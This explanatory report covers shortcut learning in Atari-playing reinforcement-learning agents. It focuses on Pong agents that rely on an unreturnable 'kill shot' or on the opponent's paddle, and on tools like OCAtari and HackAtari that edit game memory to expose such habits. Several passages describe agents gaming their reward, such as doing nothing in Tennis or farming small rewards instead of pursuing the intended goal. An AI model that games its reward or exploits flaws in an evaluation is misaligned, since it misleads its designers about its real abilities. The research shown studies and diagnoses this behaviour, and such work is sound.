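# Shortcuts that Atari-playing agents learn, and how editing a game's memory exposes them

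## How agents learn Atari games, and what a shortcut is

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens next, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have been a standard test for such agents since the early 2010s, and the best agents now outscore people on them. Two agents can reach the same score in quite different ways, so the score alone doesn't show how an agent chooses its actions. Some agents depend on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action throughout training but stops being useful once the game changes slightly. In the best-known case, agents trained on Pong place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Researchers expose such shortcuts by editing the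 console's memory while the game runs, so that the cue no longer accompanies the right action.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They built it on an emulator called Stella, a program that imitates the old console closely enough to run its original games. The games appealed partly because outside developers had written them decades earlier and could not have tailored them to anyone's learning algorithm. The ALE now supports more than 100 of them, according to Hugging Face's *Atari Environment* documentation.

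The console's hardware is limited by present standards. Its screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, its joystick and single button allow 18 distinct inputs, and its working memory (RAM) holds 128 bytes. Everything that changes during a game, such as positions and scores, has to fit into those bytes. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the RAM's contents and the joystick input together determine the emulator's next state, which is why overwriting a byte or two can change how a game behaves.

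The agent plays in a loop. The emulator draws a frame (60 per second of game time), the agent picks a joystick input, the emulator advances the game, and the ALE returns a reward, usually the change in score since the previous frame. An episode is one game from reset to finish.

Agents usually receive a reduced version of the screen. Preprocessing turns each frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the four most recent squares together, 28,224 numbers in all. This method comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first paper in which a neural network learned these games directly from screen images, and later work has largely kept it.

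The agent receives four images at a time because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. In most games, it acts only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats the last action in between. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions per second, and each stack of four images spans about a fifth of a second of play. The input is grey pixels with no labels for the ball or the paddles, so the network has to learn from the rewards alone which pixels matter.

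Scores differ enormously from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues cut every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training. Agents also discount the future. The quantity they learn to maximize is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives 100 decisions from now, or about seven seconds later, counts for 0.37 of a point today.

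An agent's score is a rough guide to its skill. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can repeatedly collect a series of small rewards and ignore what a human would consider the main goal. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that none of their learning agents did as well as a policy of doing nothing, because doing nothing loses no points.

A cruder way to score well without skill is to memorize one good sequence of inputs and ignore the screen. This is possible in principle because the console had no source of randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same game. To prevent it, Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", in which the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's new input and repeats the previous one. The current default probability is 0.25, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation. Sticky actions stop memorized sequences from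 working, but they do much less against an agent that reacts to the wrong thing on the screen.

### Two families of algorithm

Value-based methods learn to predict reward. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes in the stacked frames and puts out one number for each available action. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can from then on. To play, the agent takes the action with the largest number, though in training it sometimes picks at random in order to try things out. To learn, it moves its estimate towards

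r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. In Pong, a winning shot first raises the estimates for the moments just before the ball passes the opponent, then for the moments before those, until some of the credit reaches the paddle movement that made the shot.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two techniques that keep DQN's training stable. The agent learns from random samples of its stored experience, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. It also computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally. C51, a later relative of DQN, predicts a probability distribution over future reward instead of only the average.

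Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability that the network assigns to each action, raising it for actions that turned out better than expected and lowering it for the others. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far a single update can shift those probabilities, so that one unusual batch of games does not ruin a good policy. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game in parallel and corrects for any experience gathered with a slightly outdated version of the network.

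All four methods need a lot of play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had mostly trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. By 2020 a single method had succeeded on 57 games, but DQN needed a separate network for each game, and a network trained on one could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. No step of training in either family checks which part of the picture an action depended on. If the action led to reward, the network becomes more likely to repeat it, whatever the reason it worked.

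### Pong and its opponent

The ALE's version of Pong comes from *Video Olympics* (1977), an Atari cartridge of ball games. Two paddles face each other across the screen and move only up and down. A player who misses the ball gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins. In the one-player game, "Robot Pong", the console controls the left paddle and the agent controls the right. The ALE offers the agent six inputs, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that only moving up and moving down are useful.

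The agent receives 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so its total for a game is its winning or losing margin. The total ranges from −21, if the agent never scores, to 21, if the opponent never scores. It cannot be 0 in a finished game, because the game ends only when one side reaches 21 points.

The game scholar Nick Montfort calls the opponent a "primitive" sort of AI in *Pong Resonant* (2009). According to Blüml and colleagues, its paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. This rule, which involves no chance or planning, usually keeps the left paddle close to the ball's height. The paddle must still arrive late on some shots, because a paddle that always kept up would never miss, and Mnih and colleagues' DQN agent beat this opponent by 20 points on average.

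Whether 20 is a good result depends on how others do, and a margin in Pong means nothing next to a score of several thousand in Space Invaders. Researchers therefore convert raw scores into a human-normalized score:

(agent − random) / |human − random|

"Random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a human reference player. A result of 0 means the agent does no better than random play, and 1 means it matches the human. In the 2013 experiments, random play in Pong averaged −20.4, the human expert scored −3 and DQN scored 20. DQN's result is therefore (20 + 20.4) / (−3 + 20.4) = 40.4 / 17.4, or about 2.3, which researchers would report as 230% of human performance.

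The figure depends heavily on which human is used. The expert in 2013 had practised each game for about two hours. If this person had lost by 12 points instead of 3, the figure would have been 4.8 without the agent playing any better. More importantly for this report, both scores come from the original game, so the ratio compares results there and doesn't show how either player achieved them.

### Why a high score cannot separate two rules

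One rule for playing Pong is to move the agent's paddle towards the height of the ball. Another is to move it towards the height of the opponent's paddle. If the ball is 120 pixels above the bottom of the screen, the opponent's paddle is at 117 and the agent's paddle is at 80, both rules move the agent's paddle up. They would give different actions only if the agent's paddle were already between 117 and 120, and this would hardly matter because the paddle is tall enough to hit the ball either way.

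An agent's score depends on its rule only through the actions it takes in the situations that actually come up. If two rules choose the same actions in all of those situations, they produce the same games and the same points. The training algorithm then has no grounds for preferring one to the other, and neither does a researcher who looks at the final score. Longer training does not help by itself, since it mostly adds more frames in which the two rules agree. (Real agents need not follow either rule so cleanly, of course. A network could use some mixture of the two, and the score would not reveal that either.)

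Machine learning systems are usually tested on data they have not met before, because good results in training can mislead. Bellemare and colleagues, who designed the ALE, took a form of this precaution by tuning their methods on five games and then testing them on 50 others. But on each of those 50 games, the agent first played 5,000 training episodes and was then scored on 500 episodes of the same game. This is a fair test of whether a learning method works on new games, but not of whether what an agent has learned in one game would survive a change to that game. Blüml and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the usual practice of training and testing in identical environments hides agents' reliance on shortcuts.

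### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The paper distinguishes them from rules that fail even on the training data and from overfitted rules, which fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works in both cases but fails when the examples differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule still works.

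Their toy example is an image classifier that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them almost perfectly, and it also did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort them by position, not shape. At least three rules would have fitted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule the network was using.

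In Pong, the opponent's paddle can play the part that position plays in those pictures. But Geirhos and colleagues accept that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer, and Pong rewards only points. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle and wins 21–0 has earned the maximum reward. Its rule is a shortcut only relative to something the designers wanted but never wrote down, presumably an agent that can return the ball whatever the other paddle is doing. Testing whether the agent can do that requires changing the opponent.

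A related term, goal misgeneralization, describes an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) applies the term to shortcut learning in reinforcement learning generally, including in Pong. However, a Pong agent that can no longer hit the ball may have kept its goal but lost a skill.

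## Early signs that Pong agents depend on their opponent, 2017 to 2022

A Pong agent can depend on its opponent by relying on a shot that this opponent cannot return, or by using the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball is. Several research groups noticed one of these dependencies before 2024, most of them while working on something else, such as a tool for explaining agents' decisions.

The difference matters because the two habits should fail against different opponents. An agent that relies on an unreturnable shot needs an opponent that misses it, so it should do badly against a better player. An agent that reads the opponent's paddle needs an opponent that follows the ball. It should do badly when the other paddle wanders off or stands still, although a person would find such an opponent easy to beat. (One agent could have both habits, of course.)

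### The kill shot

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained a Pong agent for 40 million frames with A3C, a policy-gradient method that learns from many copies of the game at once. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with what they called a "kill shot", which the opponent could not return. From watching the games, they first thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

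To check this, Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the current frame at a time and measured how much the network's scores for the possible actions changed. A large change meant the patch mattered to the decision. While the agent was lining up its shot, only its own paddle mattered much, and even the ball had hardly any effect. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of moves, and that it had "overfit to the particular opponent".

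This test is limited because the blur affected only the current frame, while the agent's network had a memory that carried over information from earlier frames. The agent may therefore have already worked out where the ball was going, and the test cannot rule out that it had used the opponent's paddle a moment earlier.

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) describes an even more rigid routine. Its fully trained A3C agent averaged 21.00 over 100 games, so it won every one 21–0. After the opening round, the agent played every round the same way. It hit the ball once, high up, so that the ball bounced off the wall and travelled down past the opponent, and then retreated to the lower right corner. A version trained for only 500,000 frames averaged 14.99 and followed the ball at every step. With more training, the agent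 had apparently replaced a general skill with a trick that suited one opponent.

An earlier experiment suggests that such tricks transfer poorly to other opponents. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) used the original game's two-player mode to compare a DQN agent trained only against the built-in opponent with one trained against another learning agent. After equal amounts of training, the first agent lost to the second by an average of 21–2.

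They then matched both agents against four simple programs that tried to keep the centre of their paddle level with the ball. The programs differed only in how often they could choose a new move, from every frame to every fourth frame. The agent that had trained against the built-in opponent lost on average to all four. The other agent lost to the quickest program by only 1.3 points, beat the next by 4.3, and beat the remaining two by 21–2.

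Tampuu and colleagues attribute these defeats to a strategy that exploited "an apparent weakness in the Pong algorithm", together with the agent's tendency to make simple mistakes. A misleading paddle is an unlikely cause. All four programs followed the ball, so their paddles should have been about as good a guide to its height as the built-in opponent's, and an agent that found the ball by watching the other paddle should still have been able to return it.

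### Training against opponents that change

He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022), in *Does DQN really learn?*, found that a standard DQN agent, which trains against the built-in opponent, perfects the kill shot after a few million steps. The agent always aims at the upper or lower part of the court, where the built-in opponent cannot return the ball. They suspected that this agent had learned its opponent's weaknesses instead of the game's essential skills. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that agents trained on a rebuilt version of the maze game Amidar made poor decisions after small changes to the game. Some of these changes were to the enemies, but changes to the maze and the player's starting point harmed their play most.

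He and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by making agents train against earlier versions of themselves. They used a version of the original game that let them control both paddles, and they mirrored the picture so that a single network could play on either side. They tried two schemes:

- In Pool, the program saves a copy of the agent every 250,000 steps, keeps the five most recent copies, and picks the next opponent from them at random.
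- In Chainer, the agent plays only its immediate predecessor. Once it averages more than 15 over 10 matches, it becomes the opponent for its own successor. The chain starts with a standard DQN agent that has trained for 45 million steps.

They then played agents from both schemes against that standard DQN agent. The scores below are averages over 10 matches.

| Agent | Score against the standard DQN agent |
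|---|---|
| Chainer, 1st in the chain | 16.7 |
| Chainer, 4th | 19.5 |
| Chainer, 7th | 20 |
| Pool, after 0.5 million steps | 18.2 |
| Pool, after 4 million steps | 15.1 |
| Pool, after 10 million steps | 20.2 |
| Pool, after 25 million steps | 20.4 |

The first Chainer agent had trained specifically to beat the standard agent, so its 16.7 is unsurprising. The Pool result at half a million steps is more surprising, because that agent had about a ninetieth of the standard agent's training and still beat it easily, so the amount of training cannot explain the gap.

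In another test, He and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new opponent to beat it. Against the standard DQN agent, the new opponents reached a perfect score of 21 within about a million steps. They did less well against agents from the two schemes, and later agents in each scheme were harder to beat than earlier ones.

The researchers also measured how much information about the ball each network carried. They fitted a linear formula that used the 512 numbers in the network's final hidden layer to predict the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side. The formula did somewhat better for the agents from the two schemes, accounting for 55% of the variation in that height for Pool and 57% for Chainer, compared with 41% for the standard agent. The typical error was about 17 pixels for the standard agent and between 14 and 15 for the others, on a court 82 pixels high. Always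 guessing the average height would have given an error of about 22 pixels.

None of this shows how the standard agent finds the ball. Its new opponents could return the kill shot, send back unfamiliar shots, and let their paddles drift out of line with a ball moving away from them, and any of these differences could have hurt its play. An agent that predicts poorly where the ball will land could be repeating a fixed routine or watching the opponent's paddle. He and colleagues were trying to train a stronger player, so they did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

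### The opponent's paddle as a sign of where the ball is

The idea that agents read the other paddle came from a project to build an interactive exhibit. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes the exhibit, which was meant to let people play Pong against a trained agent while a display showed which parts of its network were active. The usual software accepted moves for only one paddle, so Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own version of the game.

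Their agent was much simpler than DQN. Its standard version had a single hidden layer of 200 neurons and learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The network's input was the difference between two successive frames at half resolution, which left only what had moved.

Neuwirth and Riley used a hand-written program to control the opponent's paddle, and gave it two strategies. The "partially-tracking" opponent followed the ball when it was approaching and moved up or down at random when it was moving away. The "consistently-tracking" opponent always followed the ball, as they say the computer opponent in the Atari game does.

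Agents that trained against the partially-tracking opponent never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds of training. Against the consistently-tracking opponent, agents often won with 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. But when Neuwirth and Riley then tested such an agent against the partially-tracking opponent or a person, it did no better than random actions.

They said the results seemed to suggest that agents trained against the consistently tracking opponent were "using the opponent's paddle position as an additional indicator of ball position".

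Two features of the results suggest that the agents depended on their opponent. First, agents found the partially-tracking opponent harder to learn to beat, even though it should be the weaker player because its random movements often leave it out of place when the ball comes back. This is odd unless the other opponent was giving them some kind of help. Second, the partially-tracking paddle moves at random exactly when the ball is heading for the agent, which is when the agent must decide where to put its own paddle. An agent that had learned to match the other paddle's height would go wrong then.

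The agent also had reason to rely on the paddle because it was easier to detect than the ball. In early versions of the project, the ball sometimes vanished from the input. Subtracting one frame from the next erased a slow ball if it occupied the same pixels in both, and halving the resolution made the ball blink in and out on some paths. Neuwirth and Riley fixed both faults, but in their standard set-up the ball was still only 2 pixels wide before the resolution was halved. The paddle was much larger, and it was always moving because they had removed the option of standing still.

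They reasoned that a more visible ball might substitute for a paddle that always tracks it. When they enlarged the ball (to 6 pixels according to their text, or 8 according to the caption of their graph), the agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a person. This fits the idea that agents rely on the paddle when the ball is hard to see, but the evidence is weaker because it is unclear which opponent this agent trained against. If it was the consistently tracking one, as the paper's general rule implies, the agent learned to manage without the paddle even though the paddle was still a reliable guide. But the surrounding discussion is about the partially tracking opponent, and if the agent trained against that one, the paddle was not a reliable guide to begin with.

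Neuwirth and Riley raise a rival explanation themselves. An agent trained against only one opponent may do badly against another because it runs into situations that never came up in training. A different opponent can return the ball from different places and at different angles, and a paddle that jitters at random adds unfamiliar patterns to the input. The jitter might also explain why learning was slower against the partially-tracking opponent, since it adds noise unrelated to the agent's own play. If this explanation is right, the agent could fail against a new opponent even if it had never relied on the opponent's paddle.

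The fall to the level of random play is compatible with both explanations. If the opponent's paddle were only an "additional" indicator, one might expect the agent to keep some of its ability to return the ball. Either the agent relied on the paddle much more than that word implies, or the new scene disrupted its decisions generally. Neuwirth and Riley give no table of scores for this test and do not say how many agents they tried. They also did not test the paddle's role directly by hiding it, or by moving it separately while the ball carried on as before. Their inference is plausible and later proved to be a good guess, but their experiment does not establish it.

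### What nobody had isolated

A small network's use of the paddles in a home-made game is weak evidence about what a DQN or PPO agent does in Atari Pong. Bellemare and colleagues warned in 2012 that the Atari version is considerably more complex than versions written for research. For example, its paddle moves only on every other frame, and fully predicting the paddle's position requires knowing the player's last 18 actions.

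The work on the kill shot used the Atari game, but by the end of 2022 no group had altered the opponent's paddle in the original game while leaving a standard agent's training unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues and Weitkamp and colleagues studied agents playing the usual opponent, whose paddle stayed close to the ball's height throughout. Tampuu and colleagues and He and colleagues introduced new opponents, which changed the shots the agent faced as well as the position of the other paddle. They also changed how some of the agents trained.

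Delfosse and colleagues did this in 2024 by hiding the paddle or making it stand still, and they described the problem they found as "previously unknown". Their paper cites neither Neuwirth and Riley nor He and colleagues. The explanation had been in print since December 2021, so the phrase is too strong for the idea, though fair for the evidence that standard agents in Atari Pong have this weakness.

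## Reading and rewriting a game's memory, 2019 to 2024

Researchers can make the opponent's paddle stand still in the original Pong, a program from 1977, without having its source code. Blüml and colleagues point out that the code of the ALE's games is proprietary, so researchers cannot simply rewrite the rule that moves the paddle. Instead, they can use the emulator to change the bytes in the console's RAM that the program uses to work out its next state while the game runs.

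Blüml and colleagues call memory editing the only practical way to alter the games, which is a little too strong. Hobbyists had already disassembled many Atari games, translating the machine code back into instructions a person can read. Someone with such a listing could in principle patch the program itself, but this would take separate, fiddly work for every game. A memory edit leaves the program unchanged, adds almost no computing time, and can start or stop at any point during play.

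Knowing what to edit is the harder part. The 128 bytes, or cells, are numbered but not labeled, so a researcher who wants to move the opponent's paddle must first find out which one holds its position.

### Finding out what the cells hold

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, labelled the important memory cells in 22 games. They did this to measure how much information about a scene a neural network's internal numbers carry, not to change the games. For this they needed the correct values for every frame, such as the ball's true position. They found the cells by reading hobbyists' commented disassemblies of the games, and then checked them.

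The result was AtariARI (Atari Annotated RAM Interface), a software wrapper around the ALE that labels each frame. It covers 308 quantities. The six for Pong are the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, has 12, including a position for each of the ten cars. Anand and colleagues used the labels to train simple linear classifiers to predict each quantity from a network's internal numbers, much as He and colleagues later did for the ball in Pong.

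AtariARI only reads memory, and it returns the bytes more or less as the game stores them. These bytes are often not enough to reconstruct the scene, according to *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023). In Kangaroo, for example, the main character's position depends on several cells, and its height comes from a fixed set of values. Other games pack an object's type, direction and distance from a reference point into a single byte.

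### From cells to objects

OCAtari converts the bytes into a list of the objects in the game, with each object's category (such as "Ball"), coordinates, width, height and colour. According to OCAtari's *RAM extraction mode*, the list also includes each object's previous position, so a program can calculate how far the object has just moved. OCAtari's main purpose was to supply these lists to agents that receive objects instead of pixels, and to test software that detects objects in images.

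The OCAtari researchers began by writing a detector that uses only the picture, instead of working from disassemblies as Anand and colleagues had. Most objects in an Atari game have one colour or a few, so the detector filters the image by colour, draws a box around each patch, and uses the game's layout to identify it. In Pong, for example, the scores are always at the top of the screen and the paddles below a thick white line.

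With the detector in place, they could look for the matching memory cells:

1. An agent plays the game, either at random or with a trained DQN network. A script records the positions of the objects in the picture together with the contents of the RAM.
2. The script calculates how strongly each position correlates with each byte. OCAtari's *Find Correlation* gives the heights of the two Pong paddles as its example, and by default the script keeps the three best candidates for each.
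3. The script fits a formula that converts the byte into a screen position, using a method that ignores outliers. In the simplest case, the formula is position = a × byte + b.
4. The researchers write new values into cells and watch whether the picture changes.

The last step is necessary because correlation alone can identify the wrong byte. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the byte that holds the ball's height also correlates strongly with the paddle's height. An agent that learns from ordinary games of Pong faces much the same ambiguity. Overwriting the byte resolves it, because the ball moves and the paddle stays where it was, at least for the moment.

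The researchers also partly automated this step. The script in OCAtari's *Causative RAM* changes each cell in turn and checks a chosen rectangle of the screen for differences. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* explains how to do this by hand, by pausing a game, typing in a cell's number and a new value, and seeing whether anything has changed colour or moved.

Even this test misses some cells. OCAtari reports that a game sometimes calculates and stores a value but doesn't use it to calculate the next state. The cell holding that value can accurately record an object's position, but writing to it won't move the object.

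Other cells need decoding. In Breakout and Space Invaders, single bits determine whether the game displays an object. A byte with the value 5, or 00000101 in binary, would usually mean that two of a group of eight objects are visible. Space Invaders stores the bits in reverse order, which matters when removing a particular object.

### How well reading the memory works

OCAtari can find objects through vision extraction, which uses the picture, or RAM extraction, which uses the memory cells and the formulas fitted to them. The researchers checked the RAM method by comparing its list of objects with the vision method's, which they treated as correct. An object counted as correctly detected if both methods put its centre in nearly the same place.

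Precision is the share of objects in the RAM list that the vision method also found. Recall is the share of the vision method's objects that appear in the RAM list. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below are percentages from games that a random player played, as reported in the first version of *OCAtari*.

| Game | Precision | Recall | F1 |
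|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.5 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Pong | 90.0 | 99.1 | 94.3 |
| Freeway | 98.7 | 87.3 | 92.6 |
| Chopper Command | 89.2 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 77.9 | 99.4 | 87.4 |
| Mean of 24 games | 94.6 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

When a DQN agent played instead, the mean F1 score was 92.7. The mean for C51, which was available for fewer games, was 91.7. The lowest single result was 73.8, for C51 in Chopper Command. Trained agents probably reach busier parts of a game than random players do, which would make the objects harder to track.

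These numbers measure agreement between two methods written by the same team, which is not quite the same as accuracy. In some of the disagreements, the RAM method is right. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, so some frames don't show a ghost that is still in the maze. The RAM method still lists the ghost, which lowers its precision score. Something similar happens after a player scores in Pong, when the game briefly freezes and may not draw every object.

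RAM extraction is also up to 50 times faster than vision extraction, a large advantage for agents that train on millions of frames. In June 2023, it covered 24 games, while vision extraction covered 30. The software's online repository, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, later listed 45 games, although four were still in progress and two had only vision extraction.

OCAtari could write to a game's memory as well as read it, and the paper *OCAtari* describes three early edits. In "hard-fire" Pong, a player can speed up the ball by pressing the button when the ball hits the paddle, and the opponent sometimes does the same. In "Flappy Pong", gravity pulls both paddles down, and the player's only action is to push the paddle back up. The third edit removes the shields from Space Invaders, which makes the game much harder.

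The researchers presented these edits as new challenges for agents. The edits have a weakness as tests for shortcuts, because a person who had practised only the original game might also do badly.

### HackAtari's edits

HackAtari turned this ability to write to memory into a collection of ready-made variants, games whose rules, objects or colours differ from the version the agent trained on. It runs on top of OCAtari, and its users can combine several edits in the same game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues describe three points at which an edit can act:

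- At every step, the software can overwrite cells again and again. This is how it holds an object in place or keeps it out of the game, because the original program would otherwise soon restore it.
- At every reset, it can change the conditions in which a new game begins, such as the level or the player's starting position.
- When the ALE returns a reward, it can substitute a different one.

The reward edits may leave the game itself untouched and use the memory only as a source of information. In Skiing, the player has to pass through a series of gates, but the game gives the agent a single combined score at the end of the run, so it is hard for the agent to learn which movements helped. Delfosse and colleagues found that cell 107 counts down from 32 as the skier clears gates. Their example function pays 100 points whenever the number changes. (As printed, it would apparently also pay 100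 points when the counter returns to 32 for a new run, since the function never resets its record of the last value.)

Delfosse and colleagues intended HackAtari for four uses. The simplest is to change how things look and see whether an agent's actions depend on particular colours. If the memory cells needed for this are unknown, HackAtari can instead replace colours in the finished picture, but this takes more computing, so they recommend it mainly for testing.

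Editing memory can also change how a game behaves while its objects look the same. HackAtari can make the ball drift in Breakout, add wind to Tennis, or start Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze. Another example is Lazy Enemy, the Pong variant in which the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball.

Variants can also help agents learn through curriculum learning, in which an agent practises an easier task before a harder one. Freeway gives no reward until the chicken has crossed all ten lanes, and every collision pushes it back, so an agent that starts by moving at random may go a long time without scoring. Delfosse and colleagues found that C51 agents failed to learn the game in 10 million steps if they had to choose an action on every frame. When the cars were stopped for the first 7 million steps, the agents learned to cross, then learned to avoid moving cars in the remaining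 3 million.

The fourth use is to give agents a different objective. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and agents usually collect points by shooting enemies. Delfosse and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a reward function that encouraged rescuing divers. The new objective was less violent, though it still gave 0.05 for destroying an enemy, compared with 0.1 for reaching a diver.

Changes to appearance and behaviour are the most useful for exposing shortcuts because they allow a zero-shot test. In this test, a trained agent plays the variant without further training, so it has no chance to replace its old rule with a better one.

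### Black cars and cars in columns

Some of these edits are simple. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and setting all ten to 0 turns every car black. The cars keep their positions and speeds, so the right moment to cross does not change. An agent that responds to where the cars are should play as well as it did in the original game, but one that depends on their colours may not.

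Delfosse and colleagues report that the movement of the cars depends on cells 33 to 43. That is eleven cells for ten cars, perhaps because number ranges in Python, which the software is written in, leave out their last value. If the software writes the same number into all the cells, the cars travel at the same speed and drive in columns.

This edit changes the timing of the traffic, so it tests whether an agent responds to how the cars move. An agent that watches the cars can wait for a gap, as a person would, but one that has learned a sequence of movements to suit the usual speeds may walk into a car. The colours and speeds have separate cells, so a researcher can apply each edit alone to see which causes a problem, or apply both together.

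HackAtari's online list of edits, *Modifications*, has since grown to 19 entries for Freeway. Some sound alike but test very different things. One removes the cars, which makes crossing trivial. Another makes the cars invisible. The separate entry for disabling cars suggests that invisible ones can still hit the chicken, which would make this version harder for people as well.

### Building Lazy Enemy

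The Pong edit is more complicated because it has to switch on and off during play. The opponent's paddle should stand still while the ball travels towards the agent, and move normally once the agent has returned the ball. The software therefore has to track the ball's direction.

The agent's paddle is on the right, so the ball is approaching it whenever the ball's horizontal position increases. In pseudocode, the edit looks like this:

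```
saved_height = memory[21]        # opponent's paddle
previous_x = ball_x

after each step of the game:
    if ball_x > previous_x:      # ball moving towards the agent
        memory[21] = saved_height
    else:
        saved_height = memory[21]
    previous_x = ball_x
```

While the ball moves left, the software only records the paddle's height. When the opponent hits the ball and it starts to move right, the software stops recording and begins to write the last recorded height back into memory. With some invented numbers, four successive steps might look like this:

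| Ball's horizontal position | Paddle height after the game's own move | Paddle height after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 24, moving left | 90 | 90 |
| 20, moving left | 92 | 92 |
| 24, moving right | 94 | 92 |
| 28, moving right | 94 | 92 |

The game still runs the rule that makes the paddle follow the ball. In the last two rows, the game moves the paddle up to 94 and the edit puts it back at 92. The paddle stays in place only because the edit undoes each move, and it follows the ball again as soon as the editing stops.

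The 2024 version of HackAtari finds the ball's direction by comparing two positions, as in the pseudocode. In their 2025 paper, Blüml and colleagues instead describe reading the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means the ball is heading for the agent.

The choice of cell 21 is important, because Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle twice, in cells 21 and 50. Delfosse and colleagues report that a new value in cell 50 has no effect, because the program doesn't use it and overwrites it at the next step. A new value in cell 21 does change what the paddle does. The program may well work roughly as follows:

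```
new_height = memory[21] moved up or down, depending on the ball
memory[21] = new_height
memory[50] = new_height
```

In a program like this, cell 50 holds a copy of the result, so the program soon overwrites any change made there. The calculation starts from cell 21, so a change to that cell carries over to the next step. Both cells would track the paddle closely during ordinary play, and no amount of recorded play could show which of them controls it. A researcher has to write to each cell and see whether the paddle responds.

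Lazy Enemy comes close to separating the two habits that earlier studies of Pong had not told apart. It makes the opponent start chasing the ball late, but leaves the agent's paddle, the scoring and the ball's movement unchanged. The opponent should therefore be no better than before at reaching a difficult shot, so an agent that depends on a kill shot should still win, while one that reads the opponent's paddle should struggle. Trained agents lost badly, but the scores alone are not enough to interpret those results.

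The separation is not perfect, because a paddle that starts moving late may hit the ball with a different part of its surface, which could send it back at an angle the agent has rarely seen. Still, the shots should change much less than when researchers replace the whole opponent.

The list of Pong edits now includes some that closely resemble Lazy Enemy. One adds random movements to the opponent's paddle. Another makes the opponent's paddle move in parallel with the agent's, which would not help an agent that simply copied the opponent's height, because the opponent would be following it. A separate edit hides the opponent, but only by removing its paddle from the list of objects. This has no effect on a pixel agent with the standard input, because the paddle still appears in the image.

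### What memory edits cannot do

HackAtari grew quickly. Delfosse and colleagues counted 50 variants of 16 games in 2024, although their paper's appendix lists edits for 19. A year later, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variants across more than 33 games. The number of variants is a rough measure, since many edits come in several strengths or colours. Still, most researchers who want to test an agent on a familiar Atari game can now find a ready-made variant.

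The method can change only what the game keeps in RAM. It can't edit the cartridge, which holds the program and much of its artwork. A 2024 revision of *OCAtari* notes that this includes the mazes in Ms. Pac-Man. HackAtari can start the game in a different maze because the game already contains several and the RAM records which one is in use, but it can't draw a new one.

It is also easier to remove something from a game than to add something. Most edits cancel a danger, stop a movement or keep a supply such as fuel at its maximum. Some add effects such as gravity or drifting balls, which the software produces by changing a position slightly at every step. Giving Pong's opponent a cleverer strategy, however, requires someone to write that strategy separately and use it to overwrite the paddle's position.

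Most edits alter or remove one part of a game, so most variants should be simplifications, meaning that they are no harder for a person than the original. Blüml and colleagues want such variants because a low score on a harder game might only show that the game is harder.

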